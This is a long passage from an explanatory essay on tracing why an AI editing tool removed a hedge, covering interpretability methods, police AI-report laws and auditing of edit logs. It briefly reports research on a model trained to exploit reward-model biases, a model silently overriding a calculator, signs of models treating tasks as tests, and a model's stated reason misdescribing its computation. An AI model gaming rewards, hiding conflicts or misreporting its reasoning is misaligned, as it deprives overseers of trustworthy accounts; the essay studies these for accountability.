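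The model's account is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph shows a rough estimate where the account describes carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do sums by a different process. This case compares a stated reason with the calculation itself, whereas the experiments with planted hints compared stated reasons with the effect of an input. A model that says it cut a word "for concision" could also be imitating an explanation, because human editors usually give that reason.

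### The search for a hedging feature

The hypothetical table assumes that models have features for hedging, and there is some evidence that they do. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats a model's verbal uncertainty as a single direction in its activations. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) adds evidence from a test on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers boosted 20 uncertainty features to up to five times their usual strength, and a judging model rated the answers as less certain. The effect grew with the boost for improbable statements, but it was small for probable ones, where the "very certain" answers stayed that way.

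A feature labelled "uncertainty" could still be the wrong one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments that changed a model's confidence ratings for its own answers, which were only a few tokens long and contained no hedging words. A model's confidence rating can therefore change without any change in hedging. The "may" in the relapse sentence expresses the strength of the medical evidence rather than the model's confidence in its edit.

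Changing a verb by changing features can also be hard. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers copied five features from one prompt into another to switch the verb form that GPT-2, a small, old model, preferred. The best of their feature sets succeeded on 9 percent of 512 prompts, and the standard set succeeded on none. If a researcher suppressed the "avoid hedging" feature and "may" did not return, the effect might be spread over many other features.

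### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The replacement model is also rather approximate. For Haiku, its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the uncorrected replacement picked the same next token as the original only half the time, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easiest tokens. Error nodes account for the difference between the two models, but nobody can interpret them. For one request with deliberately garbled spelling, they made up nearly all of the part of the graph that covered the prompt, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal to its source.

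Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. A general feature for writing "may" might not exist either, in which case a researcher would have to collect many narrower ones by hand.

The graphs show only active features, which is their most serious gap in explaining a deleted word. If the house-style line worked by keeping a hedging feature inactive, that feature would not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues address this by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one that names Michael Jordan and one that names an invented person. They look at features active in at least one prompt of each pair, so they can still find a feature that is inactive in the other. For the relapse sentence, the natural pair would be the context with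 and without the house-style line, so the researcher would need the rerun anyway.

### Why attention weights don't settle it

Attention seems to offer an easier answer. Whenever a model processes a token, its attention parts assign weights to the earlier tokens and copy information from them accordingly:

copied information = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_n v_n

Here α_j is the weight on token j, and v_j is the information taken from it. Software can show the weights as a heat map over the prompt. High weights on the house-style line just before the model writes "reduces" are not enough to show that the line caused the edit.

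But the weight is only half of each product. Suppose the line has a weight of 0.6 and "may" has a weight of 0.1. If the information from the line raises the score of "reduces" by 0.1 per unit of weight, and the information from "may" lowers it by 3, the effects are +0.06 and −0.3. The dim word matters five times as much as the bright line. (These numbers are invented too.)

The position of a bright spot on an attention heat map can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues found that models often store information about a passage on the punctuation or line break after it. A high weight on the full stop after the house-style line could therefore relate to almost anything before it. A model also has many attention heads in many layers, each with its own weights, so someone has to choose which heat map to show.

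Attention still matters. Attribution graphs keep it fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases where the answer depends mainly on attention.

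*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which attention did help to explain an answer. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. A graph indicated that the model had already computed the answer while reading the question, and that it attended more strongly to that earlier result than to the calculator's. The attention was informative here because the researchers also knew what information was at each position.

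### Translating activations into words

The same paper introduces a method that doesn't require anyone to label features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The researchers train them together and measure success as

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (variance of the activations)

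FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the second model does no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. Li and colleagues instead train a model on explanations that researchers have obtained by other means, but this works only for properties that researchers can already measure.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the carrot couplet again to test whether the texts describe something the model uses. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's text, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's state at the line break. This changed the rhyme about half of the time.

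The texts also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean royal records, the NLA named a historical source that the passage did not mention. General themes are more reliable than details such as a lost "may", and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a scoring model ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions with one to four false claims, the model ranked the true description higher only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

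NLAs have done no better at identifying causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent's predictions were no more accurate when it could also use an NLA or either of two other tools that read activations. An explicit statement that the prompt feature caused the behaviour appeared in the NLA's texts for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. The agent could read activations but not alter them, so the result is not evidence against experiments that suppress a feature.

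Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLA texts could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their improvements to the NLA raised most of their other scores, but not the score on this test. One explanation they offer is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, even a perfect translation of the activations behind "reduces" might mention confidence and brevity without showing which of them was needed.

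In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens asks which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in an activation affects the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

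lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into scores. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in ordinary sampling. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the top words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by suppressing the word-like representations it found. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing their representations exposed harmful tendencies that the model had not otherwise shown.

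For the relapse sentence, "confident" or "concise" might appear in the lens just before "reduces". But the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The fluency result suggests a bigger problem, because if a model can write well without these representations, it could also delete the word "may" without them, and the lens would show nothing relevant.

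### From one word to a whole manuscript

An attribution graph explains one output token. A rewritten manuscript of 10,000 tokens would need 10,000 graphs, and a single pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. NLAs are easier to read but take too much compute to run on every token of a long text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model was treating its task as a possible test, they sampled 50 tokens per transcript. In one experiment, the sample often missed these signs even when the model's output explicitly described the task as a possible test.

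Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the amount of translation needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and translating the average. This made it easier to detect passages in which the model had invented facts, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage. But it also made it harder to recover a secret word that was prominent at only one point. A general tendency to make the text more confident might therefore still be detectable in the average, but the removal of a single "may" probably would not be.

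A more realistic approach is to use the diff and the reruns to find a few words that matter and examine only those. The rhyme experiment is a reason to examine earlier tokens too, but nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

### Tracing a habit to its training data

Internal methods could be most useful when a change comes from a habit the model learned in training. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score a model's responses during training. One supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the scoring biases made this word more likely, but ordinary cooking features had a larger effect. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A habit of confident writing could similarly be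 built into features for medicine or summaries, and a researcher might mistake it for knowledge of the subject.

The researchers knew where that habit came from because it had been put there on purpose. Influence methods try to find the source when nobody knows it. The most direct test would be to train the model again without a particular example, which is far too expensive for a large model. The standard shortcut estimates the effect from the finished model:

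influence(z) ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, L(z) is the model's error on it, and f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "reduces". ∇ shows how a quantity changes when the model's weights change slightly, and H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. A positive result means that counting the example slightly more in training would have made "reduces" more likely.

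The full matrix H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 8 billion weights would need 6.4 × 10^19 entries, and researchers have to use rough approximations. The formula also assumes a small change to a model that has finished learning from a fixed set of examples. That assumption fits poorly when later training rewards the model for its own responses. If the habit came from such rewards, there may be no training text that explains it.

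Even an exact calculation could fail to explain the edit. If the model learned to write "reduces" from 50,000 press releases, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, although removing all of them might restore the hedge. An investigator would have to choose groups of examples beforehand and estimate the effect of each group.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more practical success with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the data and found such examples.

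That evidence is convincing, though only retraining without those examples would show how much they contributed. It also isn't clear that the NLA was essential, because Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A deployer might likewise suspect that press releases taught a model to drop hedges, but can't search the training data to check.

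### Who can look inside

All of these methods need the model's weights or activations, and searching for a cause in training also needs the training data. Ordinary customers of closed models such as Claude and GPT have none of this, and an outside auditor would need the provider's cooperation to get it.

Open models are much easier to study. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone try NLAs on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, though only at one layer of each. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. Building a replacement model for an attribution graph takes considerable computing power, but it can be reused for many prompts. However, most developers who publish a model's weights don't publish its training data.

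A deployer that may need internal evidence about a medical edit should therefore use an open model from the start and archive its weights, as it would for a replay.

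## What do laws and courts ask of these records?

Lawmakers and judges have so far asked for much simpler evidence than an attribution graph. They want to know whether a model worked on a text, who used it, and sometimes what it wrote first. Some of the most specific rules concern police reports, which prosecutors usually rely on almost entirely when they file charges, according to California's public defenders, so one altered word can matter a great deal.

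Suppose an officer types the note "He may have pushed her" and a model changes it to "He pushed her", turning a possible assault into a definite one. If the accused man's lawyer later asks where that wording came from, the answer depends on which records the police had to keep.

### How Draft One writes a report

Many police departments use Draft One, a tool from the body-camera maker Axon. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the procedure. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length for the draft. Draft One then suggests details that may be missing, and the officer can type or dictate notes, which the tool will "polish" and work into the narrative. The draft has bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information. The officer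 fills these in, edits the rest, and signs a statement that the report is accurate.

The model therefore does two jobs. It writes a narrative from a transcript, and it edits the officer's own notes.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, published an investigation based on user manuals and on records it had requested from police departments. It found that Axon's log showed when an officer had asked for a draft and signed the statement, but that Draft One did not keep the original draft or any later version. Officers who used another company's records system pasted the text there, and the draft disappeared when the browser window closed. If the final report said that a suspect "made a threatening gesture", nobody could check whether the officer or the model had supplied those words, or whether a second draft from the same audio would have been different.

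The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list which reports were written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required each report to include a disclosure sentence and could search for the words "draft one".

In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, an Axon product manager said the company did not store the original draft because it wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. According to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied to the investigation that Draft One mirrored the existing police practice of saving only the final, approved report. Another Axon manager had pointed out that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either.

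That comparison is partly right, since nobody expects officers to archive every sentence they delete. But a model's draft, unlike an officer's deleted sentence, can contain claims the officer never made. EFF argues that the draft should count as a separate record from a separate party.

Storage wasn't a technical obstacle either. Axon's *FAQ* describes a programme, from which police departments may withdraw, in which a language model compares drafts with the reports officers submit and summarises the edits, with personal details removed. Axon can keep those summaries for up to seven years. So the company could study how officers changed its drafts, but a defence lawyer couldn't see how an officer had changed a particular draft.

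### What Draft One keeps now

Axon has since added an option to keep original drafts. According to the user guide, revised in May 2026, Axon released it in December 2025 in response to new legislation. The option is off by default so that departments can first update their policies. It is available only to law enforcement in the United States.

| Item | Does Draft One keep it? |
|---|---|
| Officer's typed or dictated notes | No, only the fact that the officer gave some |
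| Incident type, charge level, arrest | Yes, in the audit trail |
| Model's original draft | Only if the department has switched retention on |
| Versions between the draft and the final report | No |
| Signed statement | Yes, with its full wording |

With retention on, a lawyer can compare the draft with the final report and see whether the officer added "pushed" or kept the model's wording, which is an improvement on 2025. But if both versions read "He pushed her", the comparison shows no change, and the note that contained "may" no longer exists. If the officer had said "he may have pushed her" within range of the body camera, the recording would still include the word "may".

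The guide defines the original draft as the first version, which the officer reviews before inserting it into the report. During that review, the officer can also press "Shorter" or "Longer" or add details, and the guide doesn't explain which version Draft One then stores.

The audit trail can show some things that the texts can't. By default, Draft One does not generate drafts about felonies or incidents that ended in an arrest. Because the trail records the details of each request, a supervisor can see that an officer was denied a draft, changed "felony" to "misdemeanor" and then got one. The guide also describes a usage report covering all of a department's users, which EFF had looked for in the earlier documentation but not found.

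Departments can still lose drafts by accident. One setting deletes a draft once all its source recordings reach the end of their retention period. According to the guide, a department that must keep reports longer than recordings has to leave this setting off. In Axon's own records system, redacting a narrative while partially sealing a case deletes the original draft completely.

Another Axon programme could matter more for finding causes. Axon's *Detailed description of use case Draft One customized rules* explains how the company compares drafts with final reports to extract a department's style conventions. Axon deletes each pair within six hours and keeps only the resulting rules. If these rules shape later drafts, as the name suggests, they act like the house-style line. A rule learned from officers who prefer direct sentences could make "may" less likely in a colleague's report, and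 the rule would no longer be linked to the reports it came from.

### California's rule about the first draft

California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires every police department to have a policy on AI-written reports. Each report must name the programs used and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

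The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, it must maintain an audit trail that identifies, at a minimum, the person who used AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 (Vince, 2025, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*).

SB 524 does not require a record of each edit, although some summaries claim it does. The law firm LCW's *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports* states that departments must keep all drafts and record who made changes. The legislation-tracking site BillTrack50 also says the audit trail must show who made changes.

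Those summaries resemble earlier versions of the bill. As introduced in February 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) required departments to keep every draft and the program itself to retain all changes and identify the person who made them. By September, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025), lawmakers had amended the bill to "narrow audit trail requirements". The confusion is understandable, because a July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), lists two required items in its summary but prints proposed text that still includes a third, the person who made any changes.

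The narrowing matters because comparing two texts shows only the net change between them. EFF welcomed the final law because, it said, a judge could readily see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. A judge can do this if the officer alone edited the draft by hand. But a sergeant may also have changed it, or the officer may have run a paragraph through a second AI tool. The required audit trail names the person who used AI, but it doesn't have to show who changed which words afterwards.

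The retained draft is more useful for tracing an invented fact. The July analysis recounts testimony about a medical note in which an AI tool described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user, after the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. Anyone with the recording, the first draft and the final note could establish that the model added the claim and the patient never said it. The analysis attributes the error to a statistical association between HIV and needles. This is plausible, but the three records couldn't confirm it. Someone would have to rerun the request with the HIV status or the pine needles removed.

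For AI-assisted editing, the law's definitions matter as much as its list of records. The law covers systems that write a narrative from camera recordings and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into an AI-enhanced narrative. A police union had objected that the rules might cover spell-checkers and grammar software, and the enacted wording largely addresses that objection. But the definition also seems to exclude an officer who types a whole report and asks a chatbot to make it more concise, even if the chatbot makes the report sound more certain by removing every "may".

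The definition of a first draft causes a similar problem because it covers only the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". When a model edits a person's notes, the original notes are the most informative earlier text, but the law does not require anyone to keep them.

### Utah's disclosure rule

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (SB 180, 2025) is older and requires less. It took effect on 7 May 2025. A report created wholly or partly with generative AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read it and checked its accuracy. The law does not require a saved draft or an audit trail.

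Utah's law has a wider scope, however. It defines generative AI as technology that can create content from patterns in large volumes of data, without mentioning cameras or dictation, and it covers other police records as well as reports. An officer who uses a chatbot to shorten a typed report would probably have to disclose it in Utah but not under California's section 13663. Readers in Utah would learn that AI was used, but they would have no earlier text to show what the chatbot had done.

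The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a senator's attempt to add further requirements, would have made police departments publish which safeguards they used, such as a minimum amount of human editing. Draft One can require officers to change a minimum of between 10 and 40 percent of the words. It can also insert absurd sentences that the officer must find and delete. The bill exempted spelling and grammar tools from this requirement. It passed the state senate by 28 votes to none but died in the house on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's page on the bill (2026).

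### Two orders from Arizona

In November 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Arizona, had to decide how much weight to give an AI-assisted report without knowing what the AI had done. He was ruling on whether police had shown probable cause to hold someone. ABC15, a Phoenix television station, reported two of his orders.

In a case of suspected drunk driving, the trooper disclosed in his statement that he had used Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, and added that the facts came solely from the officer's account. The paperwork did not include that original account. Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether the officer or the AI had authored the allegations. He found no probable cause and released the suspect.

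The other was a domestic disturbance in the town of Gilbert, where an officer had used Draft One. Fenzel rejected the felony charge of aggravated assault because the report itself lacked the necessary facts. According to the report, there were no specific threats, and the woman had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the lesser charges, but noted that the evidence had limited weight because he had little information about how much AI had contributed.

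These two preliminary decisions by one commissioner don't establish that Arizona courts reject AI-assisted reports, and Gilbert's police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the point. The drunk-driving order is specific about what was missing. The report was presented as a faithful edit of an officer's account, but the commissioner did not have the original text to compare it with.

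California's rule would not necessarily have helped him. It requires the police to keep the model's first draft, which isn't the officer's account, but doesn't require them to attach it to the arrest papers. A Californian judge at the same stage might see only the disclosure.

A bare disclosure can also harm honest officers. The police union that opposed California's bill predicted that defence lawyers would use the disclosure to cast doubt on reports even when AI had only corrected the grammar. The Arizona orders give that prediction some support. They also suggest that keeping the original account is a better remedy than not disclosing AI use, since an officer with the original could have shown what the software changed.

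Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county's prosecutors tried to solve the problem by sending police departments a longer sample disclosure. In it, the officer declares that AI was used only as a writing aid for grammar, organisation, formatting and "narrative clarity", and that the officer supplied all the facts. The prosecutors added that they had no definitive answer about what judges wanted. An officer who let Draft One write the first narrative from a recording could hardly sign this truthfully, but one who had only asked a chatbot for a clearer text could sign it in good faith, even though the chatbot had changed "may have pushed" to "pushed". Because the declaration records what the officer believes the software did, it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the two texts.

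### Whether a supervisor would notice

Adams et al. tested whether police supervisors, who read every report before it becomes official, can recognise AI-assisted text without a disclosure. The 92 participants held the rank of sergeant or above and had an average of 21.8 years of experience in approving reports. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. Officers had written 20 of the 80 with Draft One, according to an article by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

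The supervisors did no better than chance at telling AI-assisted reports from ordinary ones. Their AUC was 0.50, meaning that a reviewer had a 50% probability of finding a randomly chosen AI-assisted report more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, describes the difference as a fall from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. That result alone is fairly weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.038 and the study tested several qualities. All six separate ratings were also less favorable for the AI-assisted reports. If each rating were equally likely to go either way, all six would match by chance with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, as reported. But this calculation assumes the ratings are independent, and a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it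 down on more than one quality.

Experienced police managers approved about 22 percent of the reports whether or not AI had been involved. The ACLU's conclusion that these managers, unlike other readers, are not fooled by AI writing therefore seems too generous. If the officer doesn't disclose the tool and the department doesn't log it, nobody should rely on a reader, even a supervisor, to identify AI-assisted text later.

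### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than one kind of document. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some police and court work.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, and these articles don't specifically require the text before and after an edit. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and one of them, ISO/IEC 24970, is about AI system logging.

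These duties were due to apply from August 2026, and some vendors' pages still list that date. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Most writing tools will fall outside these rules anyway. A general editing assistant is not on the high-risk list. Even in a listed field, Article 6 exempts many systems that only improve work a person has already completed. The Act's introductory recitals give the example of software that improves the language of an existing document, including by aligning it with a company's brand messaging. The medical writer's tool, with its house-style line, fits that example almost exactly. The status of a tool like Draft One is less clear, but the listed police uses are tasks such as evaluating the reliability of evidence and don't include writing reports.

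Article 50 applies more broadly, covering systems that generate text whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. Systems are exempt if they have an "assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

The relapse sentence doesn't fit this exception neatly. Shortening a sentence on request is clearly standard editing, but this edit changed the sentence's meaning. A provider that classifies the tool by its function would leave the output unmarked, so the edits that most need a warning would look the same as the rest. Even if the output were marked, the mark, like a detector, wouldn't show that "may" had been removed.

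Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated text when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A medical journal with an ordinary editorial process would usually be exempt.

Only Article 86 mentions explanations directly. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone. That person has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a loan on the basis of a credit score could invoke this right. It doesn't cover the medical writer's case, because shortening her sentence is not a decision about a person and her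 tool is not a listed system.

### Which kind of "why" each rule reaches

Compared on the four questions that an editor's "why" can contain, the rules look like this:

| Rule | What changed | Who or what changed it | What caused it | Whether it is justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 13663 | Net difference between the AI draft and the final report | The program and the person who used it | No | Officer vouches for the facts |
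| Utah, SB 180 | No | That AI contributed | No | Author certifies a check for accuracy |
| EU, logging | Only if the system logs its texts | Possibly, from the logged events | May preserve some evidence | No |
| EU, Article 50 | No | That AI generated or manipulated the text | No | No |
| EU, Article 86 | No | The system's role in a decision | In part, for the decision | Gives grounds for a challenge |

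Fenzel wanted to know what the officer had originally reported and how much of the narrative the AI had written. The Arizona orders are not rules, but this missing information belongs in the first two columns. He did not need to know why the software had produced that wording, and a court deciding whether to hold someone rarely needs to know that.

A court might need to know what caused a particular wording in a lawsuit over the software itself, for instance if a department claimed that Axon's tool systematically strengthened accusations. California's rule would help because it requires the audit trail to identify the footage. An expert who still had access to the recording and the same version of the model could generate fifty new drafts from the same audio and count how often "pushed" appeared, then remove a style rule and count again. But if the officer's typed note was part of the original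 request, both tests would use incomplete context, because Draft One doesn't keep that note and no law described here requires it to.

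## What can an auditor verify?

California requires police departments to keep an audit trail, but a court can rely on the trail only if someone has checked it. An auditor, preferably an outsider with no stake in the result, does this by testing specific claims against evidence. The claim "our log contains every AI edit made in October" can be tested, because one unlogged AI edit would disprove it, but "our editing tool is accountable" is too vague to test.

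A deployer might make these six claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Procedure | Strongest justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text went in and this came out | Logged texts, a hash that an outsider received at the time, the provider's record | Recompute the hash; compare the two companies' records | Both companies recorded these texts, and nobody has changed the deployer's entry since the outsider received the hash |
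| The log is complete | Documents and their version histories | Pick edits from the documents and look for their log entries | Among edits the auditor could recognise, fewer than a stated percentage lack an entry |
| A person reviewed the edit | Approval entry, time taken, later changes, results of planted errors | Check who could use the account; count the planted errors that reviewers catch | Someone using this account accepted the edit, and reviewers here catch a stated share of such errors |
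| The tool follows its editing policy | A written policy and a random sample of edits | Have two people judge each edit separately | The tool breaks the policy in a stated share of edits, within a margin of error |
| The tool has no systematic slant | Pairs of texts that differ in one respect | Run both versions and compare the edits | For the differences tested, any slant is smaller than a stated size |
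| This edit was made for the stated reason | The full context and access to the same model | Rerun the edit with and without the stated cause, then do the same for other causes | The stated cause makes this edit more likely, by a stated amount |

In every row, the conclusion is weaker than the claim. A deployer that publishes the claim when its auditor reached only the conclusion overstates the audit's findings, roughly as the model did with the relapse sentence.

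### From the log to the documents, and back

Suppose an auditor picks 100 log entries and compares each with the saved document. According to one entry, the writer accepted "The treatment reduces relapse in some patients" at 14:05, but the version saved a minute later still has "may reduce". Either the entry is false or somebody quickly restored the hedge. This test can find false entries but not missing ones, because the auditor only checks edits that are in the log.

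To find missing log entries, the auditor has to pick edits in the documents and look for the entry for each. The auditor won't find entries for edits that never happened this way. Financial auditors make the same distinction, calling it "vouching" to check records against documents and "tracing" to check documents against records.

A hash chain replaces neither test, because it protects false entries and true ones alike.

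For a worked example of tracing, suppose the word processor's version history labels every change that came from the AI tool, independently of the tool's own log. (All figures in this example are invented.) The deployer's staff made 40,000 such edits. The auditor picks 300 at random and finds a log entry for each. If a share p of all the entries is missing, the chance that a sample of 300 includes none of the gaps is

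(1 − p)^300

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the entries are missing. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.) One percent of 40,000 edits is 400. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 edits and find an entry for each. If one of the 300 edits had no entry, the bound would rise to about 1.6 percent, and the auditor should find out what went wrong with that edit before quoting any percentage.

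The bound also applies only to the average across all edits. Suppose one small team made 200 of the 40,000 edits and its logging never worked. A random sample of 300 would contain none of that team's edits about 22 percent of the time. Sampling each team and each version of the tool separately reduces this risk. So does making test edits and checking whether the log records them, which is how outsiders found the gaps in Copilot's log.

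### Edits that nobody can recognise as AI edits

The calculation needs a list of AI edits that doesn't depend on the log. If the writer pastes a sentence into a personal chatbot account and types the answer into her manuscript, the version history shows an ordinary change by her. The auditor can't sample that change as an AI edit, so the 1 percent bound doesn't cover it. There might be no such edits or thousands, and detection software won't find them in seven-word sentences.

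The auditor can instead sample from all changes, whoever made them. Suppose that of 300 changes, 240 match a logged AI request, 45 match a record of typing, and 15 match nothing. The share of AI edits with no log entry is then between zero, if none of the 15 came from a chatbot, and 5.9 percent (15 of 255), if all of them did. The auditor should report both ends of this range for the sample, and add that it assumes the writer composed the 45 typed changes, because keystrokes can't show whether the writer was copying from another screen. The range can be wide, since even Xiao's own paper had many steps without a recorded request.

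An auditor can check for missing log entries by comparing the log with the provider's bill, which takes less work than sampling. If the provider charged for 40,112 requests and the log has 40,000, at least 112 are missing. But the bill covers only the deployer's own account, so it won't show requests made through other accounts.

### What a click on "accept" shows

A logged approval at 14:05 shows that someone using the writer's account accepted the new sentence. Nakrani plans to let each reviewer sign approvals with a private cryptographic key in a future version of AuditWeave. A key would be harder to misuse than a shared password, though a colleague could presumably still sign from a reviewer's unlocked laptop.

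Timing can disprove a review more easily than it can confirm one. If a writer approves thirty edits in twenty seconds, they can't have read them all. Three minutes is long enough to read one sentence carefully, but the writer may have been doing something else. How often staff change the model's text is just as ambiguous. In the hospital scenario that Ojewale and colleagues describe, the clinical leadership had documented that it expected clinicians to review and edit every suggestion. If the log shows that clinicians accepted most drafts unchanged, they may have stopped reading them, or the drafts may have been good.

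Planted errors are a clearer test of whether reviewers catch bad edits. A deployer could insert 50 edits that each drop a hedge, count how many the reviewers reject, and then remove the rest. If reviewers reject 35, their estimated catch rate for such errors is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 56 to 81 percent. Draft One's absurd sentences are a crude version of this test, because they are much easier to spot than a missing "may". The test measures reviewers as a group, so it can't show whether a particular writer noticed a particular change.

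Giving reviewers more information doesn't guarantee a more careful review. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, had 26 NASA scientists and engineers edit two AI-written texts of about 300 words. One compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. For one text, participants used a chatbot whose answers linked to passages in the papers. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits the chatbot's answers into separate claims, matches each claim with evidence, and marks unsupported claims as well as points from the papers that the answer left out. (So the provenance here is the source of a claim, rather than a history of edits.)

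Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary links and 3.68 with PaperTrail. Participants' editing hardly differed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured it as

reliance = 1 − (words inserted, deleted or replaced) / (number of words in the longer version)

where 1 means that a participant changed nothing. The averages were 0.73 with the links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the links, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, that relationship disappeared.

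Participants had about 20 minutes for each text, the system was slow, and over half mentioned the lack of time. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. People with more time might act on their doubts, and a study of 26 people can't rule out a modest effect. The measure is also too coarse to detect lost hedges. Putting one "may" back into a 300-word text would change the score by less than 0.01, and the formula ignores very common words, which include "may" on some standard lists. Still, the study gives an auditor good reason not to treat the display of evidence as proof that anybody checked it.

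### Testing a policy or a slant

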